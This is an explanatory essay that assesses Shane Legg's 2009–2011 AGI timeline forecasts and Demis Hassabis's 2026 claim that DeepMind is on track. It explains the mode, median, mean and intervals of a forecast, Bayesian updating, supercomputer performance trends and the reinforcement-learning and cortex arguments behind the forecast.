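# Shane Legg's AGI forecast and Demis Hassabis's 2026 claim that DeepMind is on track

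## What Hassabis claimed in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, told Harry Stebbings, host of the venture capital podcast 20VC, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a very good chance of arriving within five years. He added that his company had expected roughly this since its founding in 2010. AGI is AI that can do the whole range of cognitive tasks people can do, though exact definitions differ. The episode, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), discussed timing only briefly and also covered drug discovery, jobs and regulation.

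In the 20VC recording *Demis Hassabis*, Stebbings asks how close AGI is, saying that some prominent people expect it as early as 2026 or 2027. Hassabis answers that he has a probability distribution over the timing, and that there is "a very good chance of it being within the next five years". Stebbings asks whether that is closer than he had thought and whether his view has changed. "Not really," Hassabis says. He says his co-founder Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would come, at a time when almost nobody worked on AI and everyone thought it was a dead end, and that the posts are still online. Hassabis says "we" used to extrapolate the growth of computing power and the progress of algorithms, and predicted that AGI would take around 20 years from the company's start. He adds, "I think we're pretty much on track."

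The dates roughly agree, since twenty years from 2010 is 2030 and five years from the interview is April 2031. But "a very good chance" is not a numerical probability, and it is not obvious whose forecast this was. Hassabis said "we", while The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* credited the prediction to Legg alone. Readers can check only Legg's forecast, because the blog posts Hassabis pointed to are Legg's.

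### Legg, Hassabis and DeepMind

Legg was a software engineer before he was an AI researcher. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he took his forecast of AGI seriously enough to go back to university, starting a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003 and winning a prize for his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the term AGI in 1997, but Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularized it with his former boss, Ben Goertzel.

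Hassabis was a chess prodigy and then a video game developer before becoming a neuroscientist. He met Legg in 2009, when Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled how this confused the few British venture capitalists he could find. The founders took no salary and had a couple of million dollars. One early program had to learn the Atari game Pong from the screen's pixels alone, and for months (two or six, he was no longer sure) it did not win a single point. As the money ran down, Hassabis wondered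 whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program scored, and soon it was winning games. His doubt during this episode does not quite fit with "Not really". A founder can keep to one date in public while wavering a good deal in private, and only the public dates can be checked.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2026). In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its labs, and Legg became chief AGI scientist of the combined Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran that lab until August 5, 2026, when he and Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). The next month the lab opened an institute to debate AGI and what follows it (Constantin, 2026, *Google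 DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg and Hassabis are two of its three heads.

Hassabis, who said the forecast was on track, had by his own account helped to make it, and he was running a business that benefits when people believe it. At Stanford he said he suspected ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of the industry's messaging. The same suspicion has to apply to him. But Legg (2009) set out his dates in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* on December 7, 2009, before there was a company to promote, so he cannot have fitted them to the boom that followed.

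### How to read a forecast of a date

Hassabis told Stebbings that he had a probability distribution and then gave one vague point on it. A forecast distribution is a spread of probability over possible arrival dates, as opposed to a single date. Suppose a homeowner asks a builder how long a new kitchen will take. Most such jobs take five to seven weeks, a few go faster, and once in a while a supplier goes bankrupt and the work drags on for months. With invented numbers, an honest answer might look like this:

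| Week in which the kitchen is finished | Chance | Chance that it is finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 30% | 45% |
| 6 | 20% | 65% |
| 7 | 15% | 80% |
| 8 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% |
| 20 | 5% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely date, here week 5. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, here week 6. The mean is the average date, weighted by probability, here 6.6 weeks. The rare disaster makes the mean later. If the worst case were week 10 instead of week 20, the mean would fall to 6.1 weeks, but the mode and median wouldn't change. A 90% interval is the range that the forecaster thinks is 90% likely to contain the event. For the kitchen, it runs from week 4 to week 10, with a 5% chance on either side.

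The builder could quote "five weeks", "six weeks" or "nearly seven" and be reporting the same belief each time. When a forecast spans decades, these figures can differ by years. Legg has given all three kinds of figure. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he put his mode at about 2025 and his mean at 2028, and the 2011 forecast that TIME quotes, a 50% chance by 2028, is a median. Hassabis didn't say which kind his "around 20 years" was. Someone who reads it as a deadline will judge it more harshly than someone who reads it as the middle of a wide range.

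### Evidence before the date

If six weeks pass without a finished kitchen, that hardly refutes the builder's forecast, because he gave that outcome a 35% chance. But he should now rule out weeks 3 to 6 and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 100%. The median moves from week 6 to week 8, and the chance of finishing by week 8 falls from 90% to 71% (25 parts in 35). This happens without any change in his view of how kitchens get built. Waiting without a result lowers the chance of meeting any given date, as long as the forecast gave some probability to the weeks already gone.

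The same arithmetic applies to AGI. Someone who in 2010 thought AGI had some chance of arriving before 2026 should now give it a lower chance of arriving by 2031 than they did then, if all they have learned since is that it has not arrived. For Hassabis to be as confident of 2031 as he was at the start, he needs evidence of progress strong enough to make up for the years that have passed without AGI.

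The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely it was under a rival forecast. If a neighbor gave the builder only a 10% chance of finishing within six weeks, the unfinished kitchen was 35% likely on the builder's forecast and 90% likely on the neighbor's, which favors the neighbor by a factor of about 2.6. An onlooker who started out undecided should now put about 28% on the builder's forecast. Evidence can also favor the builder long before the job is due. If the cabinets are up by week 3, and this was 80% likely on his schedule but 20% likely on the neighbor's, the undecided onlooker should move to 80% in his favor. The kitchen still isn't usable, though, because the worktop may be on back order, and having the cabinets up doesn't show when it will arrive.

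Hassabis told Stebbings that AI was further ahead in most areas than he had expected, although some big things, such as the ability to go on learning after training, were still missing. He also said there was a 50-50 chance that AGI needs breakthroughs nobody has made yet. If it does, good progress in other areas is weak evidence of how long those breakthroughs will take. Sixteen of the twenty years have passed since 2010, but there is no agreed way to measure whether AI is four fifths of the way to AGI.

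AGI's arrival in 2030 would support the predicted date, but a single event cannot show whether the right probability was 50% or 70%. A late arrival would not flatly refute a forecast that gave some probability to much later dates. Similarly, if a builder put the risk of a kitchen being finished in week 20 at 5%, finishing it that week would not prove his estimate wrong. It would still count against him, and heavily if a rival had predicted week 20.

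### What "on track" means

At its weakest, "on track" means only that the forecast date has not passed, which is true of every forecast for 2030. It can also mean that AI in 2026 is about as capable as the forecasters' reasoning implied. Hassabis seems to have meant something stronger, since he was explaining why he expected AGI within five years. A fair test of the stronger claim is whether someone who knows everything that has happened since 2010 would still center the forecast around the same date.

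Whether DeepMind is on track depends first on what they predicted. The forecast of "around 20 years" has about four years left, but the year Legg gave as the single most likely in his 2009 post has already passed.

The reasoning behind the forecast matters as much as the date, because a forecast that is right by luck gives no reason to trust it for the remaining years. Hassabis described the reasoning as an extrapolation of computing power and algorithms. At Stanford he said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, had learned language from the internet without having to act in the world. Anyone judging the forecast has to decide whether a surprise of that size undermines the original reasoning or is the kind of algorithmic progress the extrapolation had assumed.

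Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses a definition that is stricter in one way, requiring programs that perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. OpenAI's definition is less demanding, requiring only most of the cognitive work that has economic value. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. If they are right, the forecast was too late. Legg disagreed in September 2026, doubting that Astra met even OpenAI's definition, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of his remarks to the Financial Times. Legg had predicted in 2009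 that skeptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came, though his own reasons for denying it may well be good.

A forecaster who moves the date every year will always look on track, so it also matters whether Legg and Hassabis kept to theirs. Asked whether his had changed, Hassabis said "Not really", but that answer was soon out of date. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May that he expected AGI in four years or sooner, and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) later put his estimate at two to three years. If the original forecast was for about 2030, these newer estimates would make it slightly too cautious.

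"A very good chance" should also be compared with the probability that the original forecast now implies. That probability can be calculated by removing the years that have passed from the original distribution and rescaling the rest. If the result is well below what Hassabis now believes, the evidence from the past sixteen years has to justify the difference.

The last comparison is with other people's forecasts, since forecasters deserve little credit for a prediction everyone shared. Hassabis says that in 2010 nearly everyone thought AI was a dead end, and Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honored researchers, had both thought him "pretty crazy". By 2023 Hinton and Bengio both expected human-level AI within five to 20 years. The forecast therefore looks bold for its time, though Legg told TIME that he first made it after reading *The Age of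 Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who may deserve part of the credit.

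## What Legg predicted between 1999 and 2011

Legg predicted when human-level AI would arrive at least five times between 31 October 2009 and 31 December 2011, in a talk, three blog posts and an interview. The predicted dates differ slightly, and none of his central estimates is 2030, twenty years after DeepMind's founding. He also wrote that he had held the core of the forecast since 1999, though the evidence for that is his own statement ten years later.

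| When | What Legg predicted | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, by his later account | "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025" | 2025, no probability |
| October 31, 2009 (talk) | A scenario for "the early 2020's" that ends in superintelligence | Early 2020s, no probability |
| December 7, 2009 (blog) | "my mode is about 2025", with a later expected value | Mode 2025, mean 2028, 90% interval 2018 to 2036 |
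| December 2010 (blog) | "a log-normal distribution", consistent with his view since 1999 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| 2011 (interview) | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halts progress | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 31, 2011 (blog) | The same forecast, "unchanged", barring something like a nuclear war | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |

### From a single year to a distribution

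Legg wrote in his December 2009 post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that his prediction "for the last 10 years" had been 2025. A year later, in *Goodbye 2010*, he called it his longest-running prediction and dated it to 1999. By his account, for most of that time he predicted only a year, without giving probabilities.

The first of the five statements was the least precise. On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the British transhumanist group UKH+. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the last slide two days later. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10^15 arithmetic operations per second). Researchers would have powerful algorithms to explain and replicate deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, and would understand fairly well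 how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and some would get promising results that gave them access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. An algorithm that was almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on one of those machines. Legg expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

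The slide is better read as a description of an early arrival than as a forecast. Legg attached no probability to the scenario, and five weeks later he put his most likely year for AGI at about 2025. That is later than the "early 2020's", and it refers to human-level AI, not superintelligence. Someone warning about a danger has good reason to dwell on the early cases, since those leave the least time to prepare. Wood, however, took the slide as a forecast and thought it reckless to count on AGI taking longer than the 2020s.

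In the December post, Legg kept the same most likely year, but his average came out three years later, at 2028. He said this was because working through his beliefs systematically had shown him how much probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic during the year. He suggested that his 90% interval, 2018 to 2036, was perhaps more useful than either single figure. David McFadzean drew a graph of the whole forecast.

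The interval also drew the sharpest criticism. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on risks from AI, doubted that other people of similar ability and knowledge would give similar dates. If they wouldn't, he wrote, Legg could not be 90% sure of an 18-year window without a good explanation of why they disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about what it meant for AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he did not expect cognitive science to help much with AGI.

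Shulman had the stronger argument. Nobody in 2009 knew how to build AGI, and agreement among a few like-minded acquaintances is weak evidence for so narrow a window. It is still unknown whether the window was too narrow, because its last ten years have not happened yet.

In "Goodbye 2010", Legg kept the same mode and mean and said the distribution was log-normal, meaning lopsided, with a long tail of late dates. The median of such a distribution falls between the mode and the mean, at about 2027 here if time is measured from 2010.

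In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, interviewed experts by email about the risks of AI. The first question was by what years they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe. Legg answered with only the years 2018, 2028 and 2050. The median that TIME and others later quoted, 2028, comes from this answer.

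On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. His most likely year was still 2025 and his average still 2028, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". In the same post, he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years.

### Where the figures disagree

The largest discrepancy is in the late tail. In 2009 Legg put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, which left at most 10% for later years. In the 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance to the years after 2050. In less than two years, the date by which he was 90% confident AGI would arrive had therefore moved at least 14 years later. The early end of his forecast may have moved earlier. If he split the remaining 10% evenly in 2009, he gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2018, compared with 10% by 2018 in the interview.

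The wording of the interview question doesn't explain this. The question asked Legg to assume no wars, no disasters and favorable political and economic development, which should have made the late dates earlier.

Legg's forecast may have given more probability to late dates from the start than his summary suggested. In an online discussion around the beginning of 2011, one commenter said Legg gave a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2045. Another was surprised, because Legg's latest post had left a different impression, but accepted the figure and pointed to the 2009 post and the graph. A 95% chance by 2045 is consistent with the published interval if nearly all of the probability outside the interval lay after 2036. Even so, a 90% chance by 2050 leaves more probability for later dates.

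The blog and interview forecasts also don't quite match in the middle. Legg gave 2028 as his mean on the blog and as his median in the interview, but the mean of a log-normal curve is always later than its median. A log-normal curve drawn through the interview's three dates would have its mode at roughly 2022 and its mean at roughly 2032. So the forecast Legg left "unchanged" at the end of 2011 was the one on his blog, not the one he had given the interviewer a few months earlier.

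He may have answered an emailed questionnaire quickly and in round numbers. Shulman's criticism may also have made Legg less sure of the window, though in that case he might have been expected to revise the blog's forecast as well. The two versions of the tail give different tests. If AGI has not arrived by 2037, the 2009 forecast will have failed at odds of ten to one or longer. Under the interview's forecast, the same test comes in 2050.

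Legg's accounts of when the view began also differ, though less seriously. In both 2009 and 2010 he traced it to 1999. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had first formed these beliefs "around 2001", after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book came out in 1999, so either date is possible. The earlier statements deserve more trust because Legg made them about ten years after the event, rather than twenty-two. The difference matters little, since on both accounts he held the view long before DeepMind existed.

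Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028 more than two decades earlier, and Fortune (2025) reported that he has said "for decades" that his median is 2028. His 2009 post contradicts both accounts. He wrote there that his estimate had been 2025 for ten years, and that he arrived at 2028 that year when he tried to be more precise. The 2028 figure was a mean, and he did not give it as a 50% date until the 2011 interview, fourteen years before the Fortune article.

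What Legg wrote at the time does not match the simple account in which he read a book around the turn of the century, wrote down 2028 and never changed it. He said "about 2025" for ten years, then found on reflection that his average was 2028, so his view hardly changed. The simpler account looks like an ordinary simplification of memory, and I would not read anything worse into it.

### Kurzweil's part in the date

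On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg said Kurzweil's book convinced him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both keep growing exponentially for decades. He inferred that this growth would make it more valuable to find algorithms that could use the extra computing power and data, so people would probably find them. He expected that during the 2020s it would then become possible to train models on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He figured that "big things would start to happen" at that point and would eventually lead to AGI.

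On this account, Kurzweil supplied the trends, which pointed to a decade, but not the year. Kurzweil is well known for predicting that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing so well that judges take it for a human. Legg originally predicted 2025, and his later mean was 2028. Because Kurzweil and Legg extended the same trends, their forecasts are partly the same argument, and their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had started from different places.

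The 2023 account may not fully reflect Legg's earlier reasoning. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his 2009 post, mentioned Kurzweil only to discuss his claim that computing power was growing at a double exponential rate, meaning that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. Legg had always been a bit skeptical of this claim but now found it somewhat more convincing. He discussed computing power and neuroscience at length but wrote nothing about growth in data. By 2023, language models trained on much of the internet had made data seem central. Legg may well have thought so in 2001 and left it out in 2009, but it is also easy in hindsight to give the most weight to whichever part of an old argument turned out best.

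### Quoting one number

People have drawn several different predictions from Legg's forecast, all using his own figures. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) used the mode in its headline, which ended "2025!" The text below said that Legg expected human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028". Those years are the mode and mean of the same distribution, but the wording makes them look like the two ends of a range. A reader who stopped there would have thought that Legg had narrowed the date to three years, when his actual interval, which the blog gave in the next sentence, was 18 years wide.

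Fortune quoted only the median. Patel confused the median with the mode when he interviewed Hassabis on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024. He told Hassabis that Legg's "modal outcome" was 2028, then said that it was maybe his median. A few months earlier, Patel had read Legg's 2011 post aloud to Legg, including the mode of 2025. Even someone who knows the material can easily confuse the two.

Critics and supporters can both quote Legg correctly and still disagree about whether his forecast has failed, because he gave several figures. As of December 2026, the mode has passed, but the median, 2028, is still more than a year away. A judgment based on his intervals could wait until 2036 or 2050.

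The critic has the weakest case of these. Legg's curve has a late tail, so the mode comes before the median, and by his own figures AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2025. A forecast this wide usually misses its most likely single year. If there is room for only one number, it should be the median, which has even odds on either side, but it would be better to give the interval too, as Legg did.

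### What Hassabis predicted in 2010

Hassabis told Stebbings that "we" had made the prediction. Legg's numbers can be checked, but Hassabis's own public statements in 2010 were much vaguer. On August 12, 2010, before a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, he gave an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He said he wanted to discover the algorithms the brain uses and implement them in an AGI system, but gave no date for when this might succeed.

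The one number Hassabis gave was for a rival approach. Some researchers hoped to reach AGI by copying the brain's structure in detail, as the Blue Brain project in Switzerland was trying to do, and he said that "we are at least 50 years away" by that method. He was dismissing the method, not predicting that AGI would arrive no earlier than 2060. The remark shows that he thought the date depended on the method, and that choosing the right one could save decades. He also acknowledged a gap in his own approach, telling The Kurzweil Library that there were no good machine-learning algorithms for getting from perception to abstract ideas, such as what a city is. That gap is equally compatible with a forecast of fifteen, twenty or forty years.

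He gave the talk two days after the interview came out. According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, he was 34 and visibly trying to control his nerves, and he began by saying he would discuss different approaches to building AGI. He named that goal in public at a time when many academics avoided the term. The pitch to investors that year, as he recalled it in the conversation McDowell published, had two steps but didn't include a schedule.

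The twenty-year figure appears in Hassabis's much later statements. In early 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "we thought of it as a 20-year project" when DeepMind started, and that he thought they were on track. He found this "kind of amazing", because people usually joke that twenty-year projects are always twenty years away. TIME's 2024 profile of Hassabis described "a 20-year plan" that was to end in AGI. By April 2026 he was describing the twenty years as something he and Legg had "predicted" by extrapolating computing power and algorithms.

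A founder who plans for twenty years is deciding how much patience to ask of staff and investors. He might sensibly choose a figure later than the date he privately thinks most likely, so his plan is not a prediction that people can hold him to. The extrapolation seems to have been mostly Legg's. When Patel asked in 2024 what had surprised him since 2010, Hassabis said that it was Legg who "always thought in terms of compute curves" and compared them loosely with the brain. But The Decoder was wrong to credit the twenty-year figure to Legg alone, since the central dates on his blog were earlier than that.

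The founders quite plausibly talked about twenty years among themselves. Hassabis has told the story in much the same way since at least 2024, and it is close to what Legg was writing. But every retelling relies on Hassabis's memory, and he was recalling the figure when 2030 had come to look like a good guess. His account is therefore much weaker evidence of what he predicted in 2010 than a dated blog post would be.

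### Is "around 20 years" a fair summary?

The forecast on Legg's blog has a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which are 15 and 18 years after 2010. Both fall short of the twenty-year mark, as does the median that the curve implies, so the forecast made AGI more likely than not to arrive before 2030.

In conversation, though, most people would round 18 years up to 20, and Hassabis did say "around". The two-year error is also small compared with Legg's interval, which ran from 2018 to 2036, and 2030 is well inside it. The interview supports Hassabis better, because 2030 falls between its median of 2028 and its implied mean of about 2032. There would be little to criticize if he had referred listeners to the interview.

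Hassabis pointed people to Legg's blog posts in 2026, when two years had become a large share of the time left. At the end of 2026, a forecast of 2028 has roughly one to two years to run, depending on whether AGI has to arrive by the start or the end of that year, while a forecast of 2030 has three to four. Rounding to 2030 also happens to favor Hassabis, since it is easier to be on track for a later date. "Around 20 years" is fair as a loose description of how DeepMind's founders saw the task, but it is two to five years too generous as a test of the forecast in Legg's posts.

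## Why Legg expected AGI by the late 2020s, and how his reasons held up

Legg gave his reasons in the same post as his dates, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He argued that supercomputers would keep getting faster at the same pace, so lack of computing power would no longer stop anyone from building AGI. The open question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Legg thought neuroscientists already knew enough about how the brain learns from reward to guide AGI design. They knew much less about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception and abstract thought. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute for the cortex within ten years.

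Legg settled on 2025 before he had some of these arguments. He had been predicting that year for ten years by the time of the post, and he wrote that he had encountered far more neuroscience in 2009 than ever before, yet his most likely year did not change. The post therefore seems to support a date he already had in mind more than it derives one. Several of the arguments were specific enough to check.

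### Faster supercomputers

Legg had plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years. He used estimated scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves a large system of linear equations. The first two points after 2010 were for machines already partly built, and the 2019 point, which he drew in grey, was for one that IBM was only discussing. From this trend he predicted about 10^18 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), or one exaflop, by 2020. He also saw the trend heading for 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit after 2020, and called that "just plain nuts".

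The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, uses the same benchmark with 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. In November 2020, Japan's Fugaku ranked first at 4.42 × 10^17 FLOPS (TOP500, 2020), a little under half of what Legg had predicted. The fastest machine in November 2009 ran at about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOPS, so Legg had predicted nearly 570-fold growth, and the actual growth by November 2020 was about 250-fold. The first machine past 10^18 FLOPS was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which TOP500 announced in May 2022 in *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). It came about a year and a half late, a small error for a forecast made eleven years ahead.

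The forecast of 10^20 looks much worse on this benchmark. In June 2026 TOP500 (2026) put China's LineShine first, at 2.198 × 10^18, and in November TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten. The record has risen fivefold in six years, or about 31% a year. At that rate it would reach 10^20 in 2041. To get there before 2030, it would have to more than triple every year.

Neural networks don't need 16 digits, though. Numbers stored in 16 bits have only about three digits of precision, which is usually enough for most of the arithmetic in training, and a chip can do far more 16-bit operations per second. Supercomputer centers also run a mixed-precision version of LINPACK, which does most of the calculation at low precision and then corrects the answer. Fugaku had passed 10^18 operations per second on that version by June 2020.

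People usually quote a looser figure for AI clusters, the advertised peak speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. By this measure, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPS in March 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures such sites in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip with an advertised 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOPS. According to its records, the largest site reached 100,000 H100 equivalents, or about 10^20 FLOPS, in September 2024. Colossus 2, in Memphis, had about 1.11 million H100 equivalents by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Even at a tenth of its advertised peak, it would exceed Legg's figure for 2030.

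| Way of counting | First machine past 10^18 FLOPS | Highest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit LINPACK, measured | May 2022 | 2.2 × 10^18 |
| Mixed-precision LINPACK, measured | June 2020 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 16-bit peak, advertised | 2019 or earlier | about 1.1 × 10^21 |

Summit, an older machine at Oak Ridge, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It scored 1.5 × 10^17 on 64-bit LINPACK and 5.5 × 10^17 on the mixed-precision version. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Colossus as over 50 times as fast as Summit, which implies that Summit's advertised 16-bit peak was a little under 4 × 10^18. Summit therefore missed Legg's mark for 2020 by a factor of almost seven on 64-bit LINPACK, but beat it by a factor of almost four on advertised 16-bit peak.

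Legg's graph used LINPACK. On that measure, his forecast for 2020 narrowly missed, and his forecast for 2030 almost certainly will too. But his argument depended on computing power that people could use for AI, and his forecast for that was too cautious. He didn't hold strictly to LINPACK himself, since a few lines later he measured a desktop PC in 32-bit arithmetic. Low-precision performance is the better test of his argument about AGI, though LINPACK better tests his skill at forecasting supercomputers. Because the two measures give different results, someone who picks one after seeing the results can reach either verdict.

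Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*, attributes the split between the two counts to AI data centers' demand for new hardware, which has made traditional supercomputers a lower priority. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Demand from AI data centers can't be the whole explanation, since TOP500 was already describing flattening growth in November 2020, well before the rush to build them.

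Spending explains much of the rest. Colossus 2 is roughly 500 times as fast as LineShine, comparing its advertised 16-bit peak with LineShine's measured 64-bit score. A factor of about 22 comes from size, since Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power for its computers and LineShine draws 42. The other factor of about 23 comes from more operations per watt, which reflects Colossus 2's lower precision, its specialized chips and the use of its peak speed. Its owner spent an estimated $35.8 billion on it. Legg's graph extended a trend in the performance of the fastest scientific machine, and he did not suggest in his post that companies would start building on this scale.

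His expectations for smaller machines held up less well. Wood reported that Legg's Halloween scenario assumed petaflop desktops by the early 2020s. In December 2009 Legg put a PC with two high-end graphics cards at about 10^13 FLOPS. Two of Nvidia's RTX 4090 cards, the top consumer model of 2022, have a combined 32-bit peak of about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPS, or a sixth of a petaflop. They pass a petaflop only in 8-bit arithmetic.

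Legg's judgement about the type of chip was much better. He had read a paper reporting that graphics cards trained large deep belief networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. When a commenter objected that the brain runs on 30 watts and that computer hardware seemed to be developing in the wrong direction, Legg answered that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed. A chip with a tenth of the speed and 100 times as many cores could therefore do ten times the work on the same power, provided the work could be split up and done in parallel. He wrote that graphics chips were moving towards this design, and so becoming more like the brain. AI researchers have relied on chips of this kind ever since.

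### Whether computing power was still an obstacle

Legg concluded from his graph that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in whether people could build AGI. Sixteen years later, in April 2026, Stebbings asked Legg's co-founder Hassabis on 20VC what the biggest bottlenecks were. Although machines had become vastly faster, Hassabis answered, "I think compute is the big one."

Legg was asking whether AGI was possible at all, while Hassabis was describing what holds back a company competing with others. Hassabis wanted more computing power partly to train larger models, which he said still brought substantial returns, if somewhat smaller than at first. He also wanted it for experiments, because a new idea that works at small scale often fails in the main system, and a lab full of researchers has many ideas to try. Legg had allowed for this second use, writing that more computing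 power would help people search for algorithms and let them get by with less efficient ones.

Even so, the conclusion was wrong for the route AI took. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10^23 operations to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. The fastest supercomputer of November 2009, running only this job at its full LINPACK speed, would have needed more than five years to perform them, and GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. A much better algorithm might have needed far less computing power. But a researcher given GPT-3's design in 2009 could not have used it, so computing power was an issue at the time.

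Hassabis also told 20VC that labs able to invent new algorithms would pull further ahead, because the last set of ideas was yielding less. So he and Legg agree that the search for algorithms matters a great deal, though Legg seems to have underestimated how much computing power that search would use.

### Learning from reward

Legg thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". The part he was most confident about was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. He wrote that the brain used essentially a form of temporal difference learning. In this method the learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it at every step:

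error = reward now + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on two seconds before an animal gets juice. At first the juice is a surprise and produces a large error. After some repetitions the light alone raises the prediction, and the juice produces almost no error. Legg pointed readers to work by Peter Dayan, his supervisor at the time, that linked this kind of learning to dopamine in the brain.

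There was evidence for three variants of reinforcement learning in the brain: actor-critic, Q-learning and Sarsa. Legg did not claim that neuroscientists had settled the details, and he wasn't looking for an exact design to copy. People had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI. He replied to a commenter that if the brain relied on it, that was a good hint that an AGI could too, and each such hint reduced the number of designs researchers had to consider.

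This prediction about what would matter held up well. DeepMind's Atari program combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, and AlphaGo, its Go program, used reinforcement learning and search to beat the world's best players. Language models differ in that they get most of their knowledge by predicting text, but developers then use reinforcement learning to make them helpful and, since about 2024, to train them to reason through problems before answering.

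It is less clear how much neuroscience contributed to this success. Computer scientists had worked out temporal difference learning in the 1980s, before anyone matched it to dopamine. Legg could have found all three variants in the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which he recommended under the post. Neuroscience gave him a useful reason to take one area of machine learning more seriously than his colleagues did, but no evidence about when AGI would come.

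### A substitute for the cortex

Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack". He could not tell how much real progress neuroscientists were making on it, and he suspected their work would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He put his hopes in machine learning instead. He guessed that within ten years, work on deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation, slow feature analysis and similar methods would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to do the cortex's job within an AGI.

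A generative model learns the patterns in its data well enough to produce similar data. A temporal model handles things that unfold over time, such as speech or movement. A hierarchical model builds abstract features out of simpler ones, for example shapes out of edges and faces out of shapes.

None of the methods Legg named produced the advance he described. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it in 2019 for GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, and in 2020 for GPT-3. A transformer reads a sequence of words or word fragments and predicts the next one. Each of its many layers weighs earlier parts of the sequence by their relevance to the current one. Legg's general description fits the transformer fairly well, because it is generative, works on sequences and builds up more abstract features through its layers, though it wasn't designed around separate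 timescales, as some of his candidates were.

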